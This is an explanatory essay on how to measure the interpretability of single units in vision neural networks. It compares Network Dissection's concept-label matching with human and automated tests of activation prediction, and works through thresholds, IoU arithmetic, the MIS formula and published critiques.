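# Matching concept labels versus predicting activations as measures of unit interpretability

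## What it means to call a single unit interpretable

A neural network for vision takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. The network learns the steps in between from a large number of example images, so researchers have to work out afterwards what those steps are. Many start with the network's smallest parts, its units, and try to establish what each one responds to. One unit may respond to table lamps, another to the heads of dogs, and another to a mixture that nobody can describe. Researchers call a unit interpretable if they can make sense of its behaviour, and they have two quite different ways of judging this. They can check the unit against a list of concepts that people have already labelled in images, or they can test whether a person who has seen some examples can predict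 how the unit will respond to new images.

### Units, activations and top-activating images

Most of the networks in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides every filter across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and computes how well each place matches the filter's pattern. This gives a grid of numbers for each filter, called the activation map, with high values where the match is good. The output of one filter is called a channel, and each channel counts as one unit. AlexNet, a network from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 pixels square, and 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer. The fully connected layers that follow have no maps. Each neuron in them outputs a single number for the whole image and counts as one unit.

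A unit's activation is the number it outputs for an image or for one place in an image. A convolutional unit outputs a number for each place, and researchers commonly average these to get one number per image. A unit's activation range consists of all the values it takes over a dataset, from lowest to highest, and these values can be very lopsided. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded one AlexNet neuron on 721,536 photographs. Its highest activation was 95, and it output exactly zero for 596,734 of the photographs.

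Researchers usually look at the top of this range. They run a dataset of images through the network, sort the images by the unit's activation and study the first few, called the top-activating images. They assume that a high activation signals the presence of some feature, so whatever these images have in common is probably that feature. Neuroscientists used a similar method when they recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats and looked for the stimuli that made each cell fire. In a synthetic version, called feature visualization, a program adjusts an artificial image step by step until it activates the unit strongly. Top-activating and synthetic images both come from one end of the range and may be a poor guide to the rest of it.

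Single units may not be the right thing to study. A layer's activations form a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a feature could lie along any direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that the axes are special in many layers because the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. This makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

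Four other kinds of network appear repeatedly alongside AlexNet. VGG has the same basic design with more layers and smaller filters. GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, applies filters of several sizes in parallel and has roughly seven thousand units. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which made it practical to train networks with 50 or 152 layers. Vision transformers mostly drop convolution. They cut the image into patches and mix information between them, and researchers typically take units from the layers that process each patch separately. Most of these networks were trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and some were trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, from the Places dataset.

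### The two definitions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied how far a network separates the factors that make up a scene. Ideally, each variable inside the network would match exactly one human concept. They therefore define interpretability "in terms of alignment with a set of human-interpretable concepts". The concepts come from Broden, a collection of images in which people (and, for colours, a program) have marked where 1,197 concepts occur, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. A unit is interpretable in this sense, which can be called concept-label alignment, if its strong activations overlap with the areas marked for one of these concepts. If the overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), exceeds 0.04, the unit is a detector for that concept. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts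 with at least one detector.

Under the other definition, activation predictability, a unit is interpretable if a person who has seen examples can predict how it will respond to new images, whether or not anyone can say what the unit detects. This definition grew out of a dispute over whether synthetic images help people understand a network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well people can predict activations in a network's intermediate layers, and it used the results to score how informative the images were. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same kind of measurement to score the units. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then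 chose which of two new images activates it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, where guessing gives 50%.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) defend this approach on philosophical grounds in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They argue that philosophers have failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories, so it would be surprising if "interpretable" had them. They think it makes more sense to treat the question as empirical and measure people's judgements. Automated versions of this approach replace the person. For example, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel present in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), uses a model of image similarity to make the choices.

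The two definitions rely on people at different points, which gives each a weakness. For concept-label alignment, people label the dataset once. A computer can then score any network in the same way, but only against the vocabulary the labellers used. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Activation predictability needs no vocabulary, but a correct prediction does not show what, if anything, the person has understood. Borowski and colleagues looked through the units in their experiment and admit that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

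*Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on the inner workings of GoogLeNet, takes a position somewhere between the two. Its glossary defines a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to "an articulable property of the input". People must be able to put the property into words, but they need not have labelled it beforehand.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that Network Dissection conflates concept alignment with interpretability. This seems fair as a complaint about the word, though Bau and colleagues stated what they meant by it. Predicting activations is not the only valid meaning of the word either. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that the field has no gold standard, and argue only that their prediction task closely mirrors how researchers study units in practice. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists a similar metric,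 the share of correct predictions people make with an explanation minus the share they make without one. Participants in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues were close to chance when they saw no example images, so nearly all of their accuracy above 50% is a gain of this kind.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Both definitions are easiest to apply when a unit responds to one thing, but many units respond to several. GoogLeNet has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. They call such a unit polysemantic. (A unit can be broad without being polysemantic. For example, one that responds to dog heads facing either left or right still detects dog heads.) The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so features share units. A space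 with *n* axes can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features, with some interference between them. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Something similar seems to happen in GoogLeNet, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature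 Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic units also arise without superposition, when a network has room for all its features at right angles but the whole set is rotated away from the units.

### Four kinds of unit

If a unit can match a label or not, and people can predict it or not, there are four possibilities.

| | People can predict its response | People find its response hard to predict |
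|---|---|---|
| A dataset label matches | Dog-head unit in GoogLeNet. Both measures reward it. | "Bus" units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 (a debatable case). Only label matching rewards them. |
| No dataset label matches | Curve and high-low frequency units in GoogLeNet. Only prediction tests reward them. | Units whose top-activating images have nothing recognisable in common. Neither measure rewards them. |

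The GoogLeNet examples come from *Zoom In*, which applied neither measure to them, so their places in the table are a judgement about how they would score. The dog-head unit is easy to judge. Dogs and heads are among the things that people label in images, and the unit responds to dog heads at many angles, so a participant who has seen a few examples should have little trouble predicting when it activates.

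Curve units respond to curved lines and boundaries of a particular orientation. When Olah and colleagues rotated images that activated one of these units, its activation fell and that of the unit for the next orientation rose. Images that activated a curve unit only moderately tended to show imperfect curves, or curves slightly off the preferred angle. Curve units are therefore very predictable, yet people don't usually label photographs with "curve at this orientation". High-low frequency units respond to fine detail on one side of a region and smoothness on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. They puzzled the researchers at first, and no one had thought to look for them. A fixed list of concepts cannot contain something that nobody has thought of, and this problem has persisted since Network Dissection. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues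 (2026) still count predefined vocabularies among the limits of existing methods for naming units.

Convincing examples of units that match a label but resist prediction are harder to find. The best candidates come from Gale and colleagues, who took the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in two versions of GoogLeNet and one of VGG-16, and checked how they responded to ImageNet photographs. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did. But buses made up less than three quarters of the 60 photographs that activated each unit most, and for at least one unit, none of the 60 showed a bus. The word "bus" is therefore a poor guide to what these units do. People might still be able to predict their activations, because participants in a forced-choice test aren't given the word and might well notice something else that the top-activating images share,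 such as rows of windows.

Units that fail on both counts are fairly common. Borowski and colleagues describe the difficult units in their experiment as having diverse example images, features that match no human concept, or several candidate features with no sign of which one matters. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel calculated the machine interpretability score (MIS) for units in 835 networks. In the networks where scores varied most, they found a separate cluster of units scoring just above 0.5, which is barely better than guessing.

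Polysemantic units can fall in different cells of the table. The cat-and-car unit might overlap enough with one label to count as a detector, and a person who has seen both cats and cars among its examples might correctly pick a new picture of a cat as one that activates it. The unit could then do well on both measures without being interpretable in the sense most people mean.

### Why the choice of definition matters

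Researchers use these scores to judge whether a new architecture or training method has made a network easier to understand. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, considerably reduced the number of unique detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Anyone who accepts their definition therefore has a reason to be wary of the technique. Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks by human prediction accuracy and found none easier to interpret than the old GoogLeNet. They concluded that scale alone will not make networks interpretable and that people will have to design for it. Others have begun to design for interpretability. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares training choices using its own automated scores. It reports that a penalty favouring sparse activations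 improved interpretability overall, whereas dropout (randomly switching off units during training) made concepts clearer but more redundant. *MonoQPM* (2026) describes a method for splitting an existing network's polysemantic features into single concepts.

The choice of measure matters even more when a score becomes a training target, a possibility Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel have in mind when they write that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". A network trained to maximise label matches would presumably develop units that fit the dictionary, while one trained to maximise the MIS would develop units whose top-activating images look alike, whether or not anyone has a word for what they show. These could be quite different networks. The two measures already disagree about existing networks. Bau and colleagues rank ResNet well above GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet has the highest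 average MIS of all 835 networks.

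## Counting the units that match labelled concepts

Network Dissection treats every unit as a crude way to outline objects in images. If a unit detects lamps, the areas where it is most active should roughly match the lamps' outlines. The number of unique detectors that Bau and colleagues report for a layer depends on a few fixed numbers in the procedure, and simple arithmetic can show what those numbers include and exclude.

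### The labelled images

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, merges five older collections of images, in most of which people had already marked things pixel by pixel. Conference slides from MIT CSAIL (2017), the laboratory where the method originated, put the total at 63,305 images. The 1,197 concepts fall into six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (These add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one category.)

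Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as cat, leg and black. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and every pixel has one of the eleven colour names. The number of images per label varies widely, averaging 38 for a scene and 59,250 for a colour.

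### From activations to a count

The program runs all of Broden through the network and records each unit's activation at every position in every image. Activations differ widely in scale between units, so each unit gets its own threshold. For unit *k*, the threshold *T*ₖ is the value that its activation *a*ₖ exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset, or P(*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ) = 0.005. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where an activation map is 13 × 13, Broden yields about 10.7 million activations per unit, of which about 53,500 exceed the threshold. Because the threshold is set over the whole dataset, a unit may exceed it across half of one image and nowhere in the next hundred.

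An activation map is much coarser than the labelled image, so the program enlarges it to the same size by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. It then sets each value in the enlarged map to 1 if it is at least *T*ₖ and to 0 otherwise. The 1s form the region that the unit marks in that image.

Let *M*(*x*) be the region the unit marks in image *x*, and *L*(*x*) the region labelled with some concept. The score for this pair of unit and concept is

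IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

where the bars count pixels, ∩ stands for the overlap and ∪ for the combined area. The program adds up the pixels from all the images before it divides, so a lamp that fills a picture counts for more than a small one in the corner. If the unit marks something in a picture without a lamp, those pixels enlarge the lower sum and reduce the score. The sums leave out images that have no label of the concept's category. An image from the texture collection may well show wood or glass that nobody marked, and it would be unfair to count a wood unit's response there as a mistake.

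The program does this for every unit-concept pair. If a unit's IoU exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, only the concept with the highest IoU counts towards the layer's unique detectors.

Counting distinct labels can give quite a different impression from counting units. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the detectors in a layer of 256 units early in training, when at least five units shared the label "mountain snowy". For the same layer late in training, MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists only 11 more detectors but more than twice as many concepts, including stove, sink and cockpit. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal paper on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) prefer to count concepts because this better captures their diversity and coverage.

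### What an IoU of 0.04 lets in

Suppose a unit marks a share *u* of all pixels, a concept covers a share *c*, and the two overlap on a share *i*. Adding *u* and *c* counts the overlap twice, so the combined area is *u* + *c* − *i*, and the IoU is *i* / (*u* + *c* − *i*). Setting the IoU to 0.04 and solving for *i* gives *i* = (*u* + *c*) / 26.

The threshold fixes *u* at about 0.5%. If the concept also covers 0.5% of pixels, the overlap has to be 1% divided by 26, or about 0.038%. In a million pixels, the unit and the concept would each cover 5,000, and only about 385 would need to be in both. The unit's precision (the share of its region that is the concept) and its recall (the share of the concept that it marks) would both be 7.7%. The unit would still count as a detector even if more than nine tenths of its region lay on other things.

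The requirements change with the size of the concept. For a unit that marks 0.5% of pixels, they are as follows.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Precision needed for an IoU of 0.04 | Recall needed for an IoU of 0.04 | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 23% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 19% | 4.8% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% | 0.10 |
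| 10% | 81% | 4.0% | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% | 0.04 |

Outside the limits in the first and last rows, a concept cannot have a detector even if the unit's region is placed perfectly. If the unit's region lies entirely inside the concept's, the IoU is 0.5% divided by *c*, which falls below 0.04 once *c* exceeds 12.5%. If the concept's region lies entirely inside the unit's, the IoU is *c* divided by 0.5%, which stays below 0.04 unless *c* is at least 0.02%. Colours come close to the upper limit. Eleven colour names cover all the pixels in Broden, so the average colour has about 9% of them, and a unit needs a precision of 74% to match it. A colour that covers more than 12.5% can have no detector. Large objects may be affected in the same way. In the late-training list, building has an IoU of 0.05 and floor has 0.04, perhaps partly because both fill so much of a picture.

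These figures are approximate. The threshold comes from the whole of Broden, but the sums run only over images labelled for the concept's category, and in those images a unit may mark more or less than 0.5% of pixels. Enlarging the map also shifts the share a little. In general, a concept can reach a score of 0.04 only if it covers between 0.04 and 25 times the area that the unit marks. For example, a unit that marks 2% of the pixels in the texture images could in principle match a texture that covers half of the pixels in those images.

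The cut-off is low but well above chance. If a unit marked pixels at random, its precision would equal the concept's share of the dataset, which is 0.5% in the worked example, rather than 7.7%. In every row of the table, the precision needed is at least eight times what random marking would give. But a unit can do better than chance without detecting the concept, because things occur together in photographs. A unit that responds to beds, for example, will overlap with pillows far more than a random one would. Gale and colleagues found that units labelled as object detectors in this way had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates when used to classify objects.

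A unit with a low IoU can still be quite good at recognising an object without outlining it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe an airplane unit with an IoU of only 0.09 in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They used the unit to identify airplanes in ImageNet photographs, applying only a cut-off to its highest activation in each photograph. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

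### What affects the score and what does not

A unit scores well if its strongest activations overlap the regions labelled with a concept, and a layer scores well if its units cover many different concepts. The program sets the 99.5% of activations below the threshold to zero, and gives an activation barely above the threshold the same weight as the unit's maximum. Two units with identical activations above the threshold but quite different ones below it would therefore get the same label and the same score.

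The count also leaves out any second concept a unit responds to, because each unit keeps only one label. Zhou and colleagues mention a GoogLeNet unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, but each can add at most one concept to the count. A unit's score also doesn't depend on how the network uses its output, so a unit that had no effect on the later layers would score as well as one that decided the classification.

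Researchers have kept using the method partly because it is fast and needs no new human data for each new network. Zhou and colleagues point out that having people judge every unit is not practical for networks as large as ResNet. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, needs about 20 minutes for an 18-layer ResNet and two hours for a 161-layer DenseNet. Anyone who repeats the analysis with the same code, network and images should get the same count. Scoring units on the whole dataset can also correct impressions that come from a few top-activating images. When Zhou and colleagues randomly mixed the units of an AlexNet layer, one mixture looked like a very consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over all of Broden showed that it was less consistent.

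The method also gives each matching unit a name, so researchers can compare what networks have learned as well as how much. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses a modified version to make this comparison, grouping labelled units under broader headings. A more extensively trained ResNet-50 had more units for animals and fewer for animal parts than the standard one.

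Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. Other choices vary between studies. Their 2020 paper raised the share of places above the threshold to 1%, which moves the size limits to 25% and 0.04%. It also took its outlines from a segmentation model, a network trained to mark objects in pictures, and used a list of 1,825 concepts. Counts from the two versions are therefore not comparable. *Net2Vec* (2018) keeps the 0.5% but binarises the map before enlarging it, and uses only the 682 concepts that have outlines, which excludes scenes and textures. It also selects the best unit for each concept on one set of images and scores it on another. The original method selects and scores on the same images, which probably inflates the winning label's score slightly, since the best of a thousand noisy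 scores is partly due to luck.

### Whether a matching unit represents the concept

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Räz (2023) welcomes a method that labels units automatically and quantitatively, but doubts that the best-matching label must be the right one. The label can come only from the program's list, and the best label on that list may still be wrong. Bas van Fraassen raised the same objection to inferring that the best available explanation is true.

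People could describe the marked regions in their own words, but the same region fits many descriptions, a problem that Räz takes from W. V. Quine. Where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The GoogLeNet unit for white ellipsoids and jets suggests that this is plausible. More photographs of ordinary planes will not show which description is right, since they all contain shiny tubes. Räz thinks that combining several methods and using synthetic datasets would help to some extent, presumably because an artificial image can contain the tube without the plane.

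Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single units represent human concepts. He sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when the network processes instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions (functional role). He thinks Network Dissection offers weak evidence for coactivation and none for functional role.

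On coactivation, Freiesleben objects that even the best units on display have an IoU of no more than 0.30, and that Bau and colleagues do not explain why they chose a cut-off of 0.04. Even in ResNet, their highest-scoring network, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". The objection about 0.30 is weaker than it looks, because a unit marks only about 0.5% of pixels and so cannot cover a large object in full. For a concept that fills 1.7% of pixels, even perfect placement would give an IoU of just 0.29. The 30 units that Bau and colleagues selected for their project page have IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293, and some may be close to the highest score they could get. The objection about 0.04 is harder to answer. If the order of networks stays the same at other cut-offs, that supports comparisons between networks, but it does not show that a particular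 unit with an IoU of 0.05 for "sink" detects sinks.

For evidence on functional role, Freiesleben cites *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, in which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off units one at a time. Removing a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Freiesleben is unimpressed, because he puts the average loss for a class at around 8%. He infers that ResNet would probably get only slightly worse at detecting airplanes if it lost all 37 of its airplane units.

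That inference looks doubtful, because removing several units together reduces accuracy much more. In the same study, removing the five units that mattered most to a class reduced accuracy on it by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues predates Freiesleben's critique but comes closest to a reply. In their VGG-16, the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed. When the researchers kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

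This answers only part of the objection. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their effect on ski resorts, regardless of their labels. A scene classifier also has no output for snow or trees, so it is hard to show that a snow unit plays the role of the concept "snow". The same paper comes closer to answering the objection with a generative adversarial network, which produces pictures that can contain trees. Removing 20 tree units from a network that draws churches cut the tree area by more than half and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Freiesleben himself calls the group's earlier work on such networks a strong step in the right direction.

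It is unclear whether units that match concepts well matter more to a network than units that don't. In the VGG-16, the units that were important to the most classes also tended to have the highest IoU. But when Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet, removing those with a lower IoU tended to reduce overall accuracy more.

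## Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

In the forced-choice test, people see example images and then pick which of two new images activates a unit more. Researchers must collect new answers from people for every unit.

### The first version, on GoogLeNet

Borowski and colleagues ran the test in a darkened room, with each participant's chin on a rest 60 centimetres from the screen. Two query photographs appeared in the middle of the screen. Up to nine reference images that activated the unit strongly appeared on one side, and up to nine that activated it weakly appeared on the other. Participants clicked a number from 1 to 3 beside their chosen image to show how confident they were. They took as long as they liked and found out after each trial whether they had been right. For people who knew nothing about neural networks, the experimenter described the strongly activating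 images as a computer program's "favorite images".

The first experiment compared synthetic reference images with photographs. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 GoogLeNet units, nine of which the researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret. Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline. Correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs.

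A second experiment, on 80 units, varied the number of reference images. Participants were 73% accurate with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% accurate with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Synthetic images helped less, with 64% and 72% accuracy in the same two conditions. The 13 lay participants did about as well as the ten experts, which suggested that later studies could recruit lay people online.

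The researchers wanted to know the best that people could do, so they made the task easy. They sorted 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the unit's average activation and used only the top 110 and bottom 110, leaving out the other 99.56%. The query images also came from these extremes. An accuracy of 92% therefore means people can usually tell images at one end of a unit's activation range from images at the other end.

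### The same test on nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues moved the test to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and used it to compare nine networks. Seven were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to images, DenseNet-201 (a very deep convolutional network), ConvNeXt-B (a recent one) and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The other two were versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 trained by CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. The networks range from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B).

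The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, so that the late layers of convolutional networks, which have more units, would not dominate the sample. The published total is 767 units, slightly more than nine times 84. They had to vary the procedure by architecture. For example, GoogLeNet's units all come from the last layers of its blocks.

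Every trial had nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images. The researchers chose the strong ones from the 200 ImageNet training photographs that activated the unit most. The top 180 served as references and the next 20 as query images. They split the 180 into nine groups by activation and took one image from each group for every trial, so that no trial had better references than another. They chose the weak images in the same way from the bottom. The training set has about 1.2 million photographs, so this standard version of the test uses only one in 6,000 from each end of the activation range, which makes it even more selective than the original. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers drew the query images from less extreme parts of the range.

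About 30 people judged each unit across ten different trials, with three people answering each trial, so that no unit's score depended on a single pair of photographs. Each participant completed 40 trials, each for a different unit. The researchers asked participants which set of reference images fitted a query image better, without suggesting a strategy or mentioning what the network was doing.

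Crowd workers are less dependable than laboratory volunteers, and the researchers screened them strictly. They rejected anyone who missed more than one of five obvious trials, spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. Of 133,310 trials, 76,000 passed all the checks. The figure of over 130,000 responses usually cited for this dataset therefore includes many that the researchers excluded from their analysis.

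With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Individual units within a network differed much more, but some of that variation is noise. If the true accuracy for a unit is 80%, a score from 30 answers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. The average over 84 units is less noisy. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of 10 points between two networks would matter in practice.

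They also looked for properties of a unit that would explain its score. How well people did was not meaningfully related to how concentrated the unit's activation was in one place or how rarely the unit was active, though either property might make a unit easier to understand.

### Replacing the person with a model of image similarity

Testing nine networks with human participants cost about $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues later estimated that testing all 70 million units of 835 networks this way would cost more than a billion dollars. The MIS avoids this cost by using the same trials but having a program make the choices instead of people. Scoring an average network takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

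The program uses DreamSim, a model that its developers tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. DreamSim converts an image into a list of numbers, and the similarity *f* of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Let *E*⁺ be the nine strongly activating reference images and *E*⁻ the nine weakly activating ones. For a query image *q*, the program first averages its similarity to each set:

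*s*(*q*, *E*) = (1/9) Σ *f*(*q*, *e*), summed over the images *e* in *E*

It then takes the difference between the two averages, which is positive if the query looks more like the strong references:

Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

Let *q*⁺ be the query image that really activates the unit more, and *q*⁻ the other one. The program has the right answer if Δ(*q*⁺) is larger than Δ(*q*⁻). Rather than score each trial as right or wrong, it turns the margin into a probability:

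*p* = σ(α · [Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)]), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, equals 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows. The MIS is the average of *p* over 20 trials with different images:

MIS = (1/20) Σ *p*ᵢ

The constant α, the only free parameter, controls how quickly the probability rises with the margin. The researchers set it so that scores for a random 5% of the human-tested units roughly matched the range of human scores. They report α = 0.16. This value cannot be a multiplier, although the formula implies that it is one. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the margin is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would give a probability of at most σ(0.16 × 4) ≈ 0.65, whereas many units have an MIS of 0.99. Presumably the program divides the margin by 0.16 instead.

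On that reading, suppose *q*⁺ has an average similarity of 0.45 to the strong references and 0.25 to the weak ones, while *q*⁻ has 0.25 and 0.40. Then Δ(*q*⁺) is 0.20, Δ(*q*⁻) is −0.15 and the margin is 0.35. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 2.2, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.90.

### How well the MIS matches people

The researchers compared the MIS with the human scores from the nine-network study. Across networks, the Pearson correlation (how closely the points fit a straight line) was 0.98, and the Spearman correlation (how closely the two rankings agree) was 0.94. Across individual units, both were 0.80.

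The correlation of 0.98 across networks is less impressive than it looks. It covers 14 conditions rather than nine networks, because two of the networks appear in several settings. The extra settings are presumably harder versions of the test, which lower the scores and widen their range. A measure can then correlate well with the scores by tracking task difficulty, even if it distinguishes networks poorly. The researchers' comparison of similarity models supports this suspicion. When they replaced DreamSim with an older model, LPIPS, the correlation across units fell to about 0.5, but the correlation across networks stayed at 0.98.

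The correlation of 0.80 across units is stronger evidence. Human scores based on 30 answers are noisy, so even a perfect measure could not match them exactly. To estimate the limit, the researchers treated each unit's human score as its true accuracy, simulated 30 new answers per unit and correlated the simulated scores with the real ones. They estimated that the highest correlation one could expect is 0.82, which the MIS nearly reaches.

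They also made predictions before collecting any human answers. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The high group's average MIS was 0.99 in both networks, and the low group's was 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 crowd workers took the usual test on these units. People did best on the high-MIS units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-MIS units, and their accuracy was close to the predicted values. The correlation between MIS and accuracy across the new units was 0.85. Picking units from the two ends makes a high correlation easier to get, but it did not guarantee that the three groups would come out in the predicted order.

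The MIS is still too high for some units and too low for others. One likely reason is that DreamSim compares whole images, while a unit may respond to a small detail. Borowski and colleagues found units for which the decisive feature seemed to be eyes or small round shapes, and a person who notices the eyes can ignore the rest of the picture. A high score also does not necessarily mean that the network has learned anything. A ResNet-50 with random weights had an average MIS above 0.5, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

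### Getting the answer by elimination

Participants can solve a trial in two ways. They can work out what the strongly activating references have in common and look for it in the query images. They can also work out what the weakly activating references have in common, find the query image that shares it, and choose the other one. Participants who use the second method may answer correctly without knowing what activates the unit.

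Participants in the first study already used elimination. Some told Borowski and colleagues that the choice was trivial once they could identify the weakly activating query image. The paper on the MIS also names elimination as a possible strategy. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study by Julien Colin and colleagues, was the first to measure how well people could do with it.

The researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs give little or no idea of what activates the unit. The researchers kept the weak references. If people succeeded only by understanding what activates a unit, their accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50%. Instead, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials on ResNet-50, and 46 participants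 were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials on ViT-B/32. Both results are significantly above chance.

The difference between the two networks' baselines is the more serious problem. If elimination added the same amount everywhere, raw scores would be too high but would still rank networks correctly. Colin and colleagues therefore subtract each network's baseline from its score in the 2023 study. ResNet-50's score of 83% becomes a gain of 23 points. ViT-B/32's score of 80% becomes a gain that they report as 27 points (26.4 when calculated from the rounded figures), which puts it ahead of ResNet-50.

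This reversal depends on the correction used. A network with a higher baseline has less room to improve, and subtraction does not account for this. The usual correction for guessing in multiple-choice exams divides the gain by the largest gain possible, and with that correction the two networks score almost the same.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the standard test | 83% | 80% |
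| Accuracy with uninformative strong references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline, in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Sampling error also makes the comparison uncertain. In a pilot for the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues found a standard deviation of 15 points. If units in these two networks vary as much, an average over 84 of them has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With the uncertainty in the baselines included, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the difference is only 3 or 4 points. The control experiment casts doubt on whether ResNet-50 is easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, but it does not establish that ViT-B/32 is easier.

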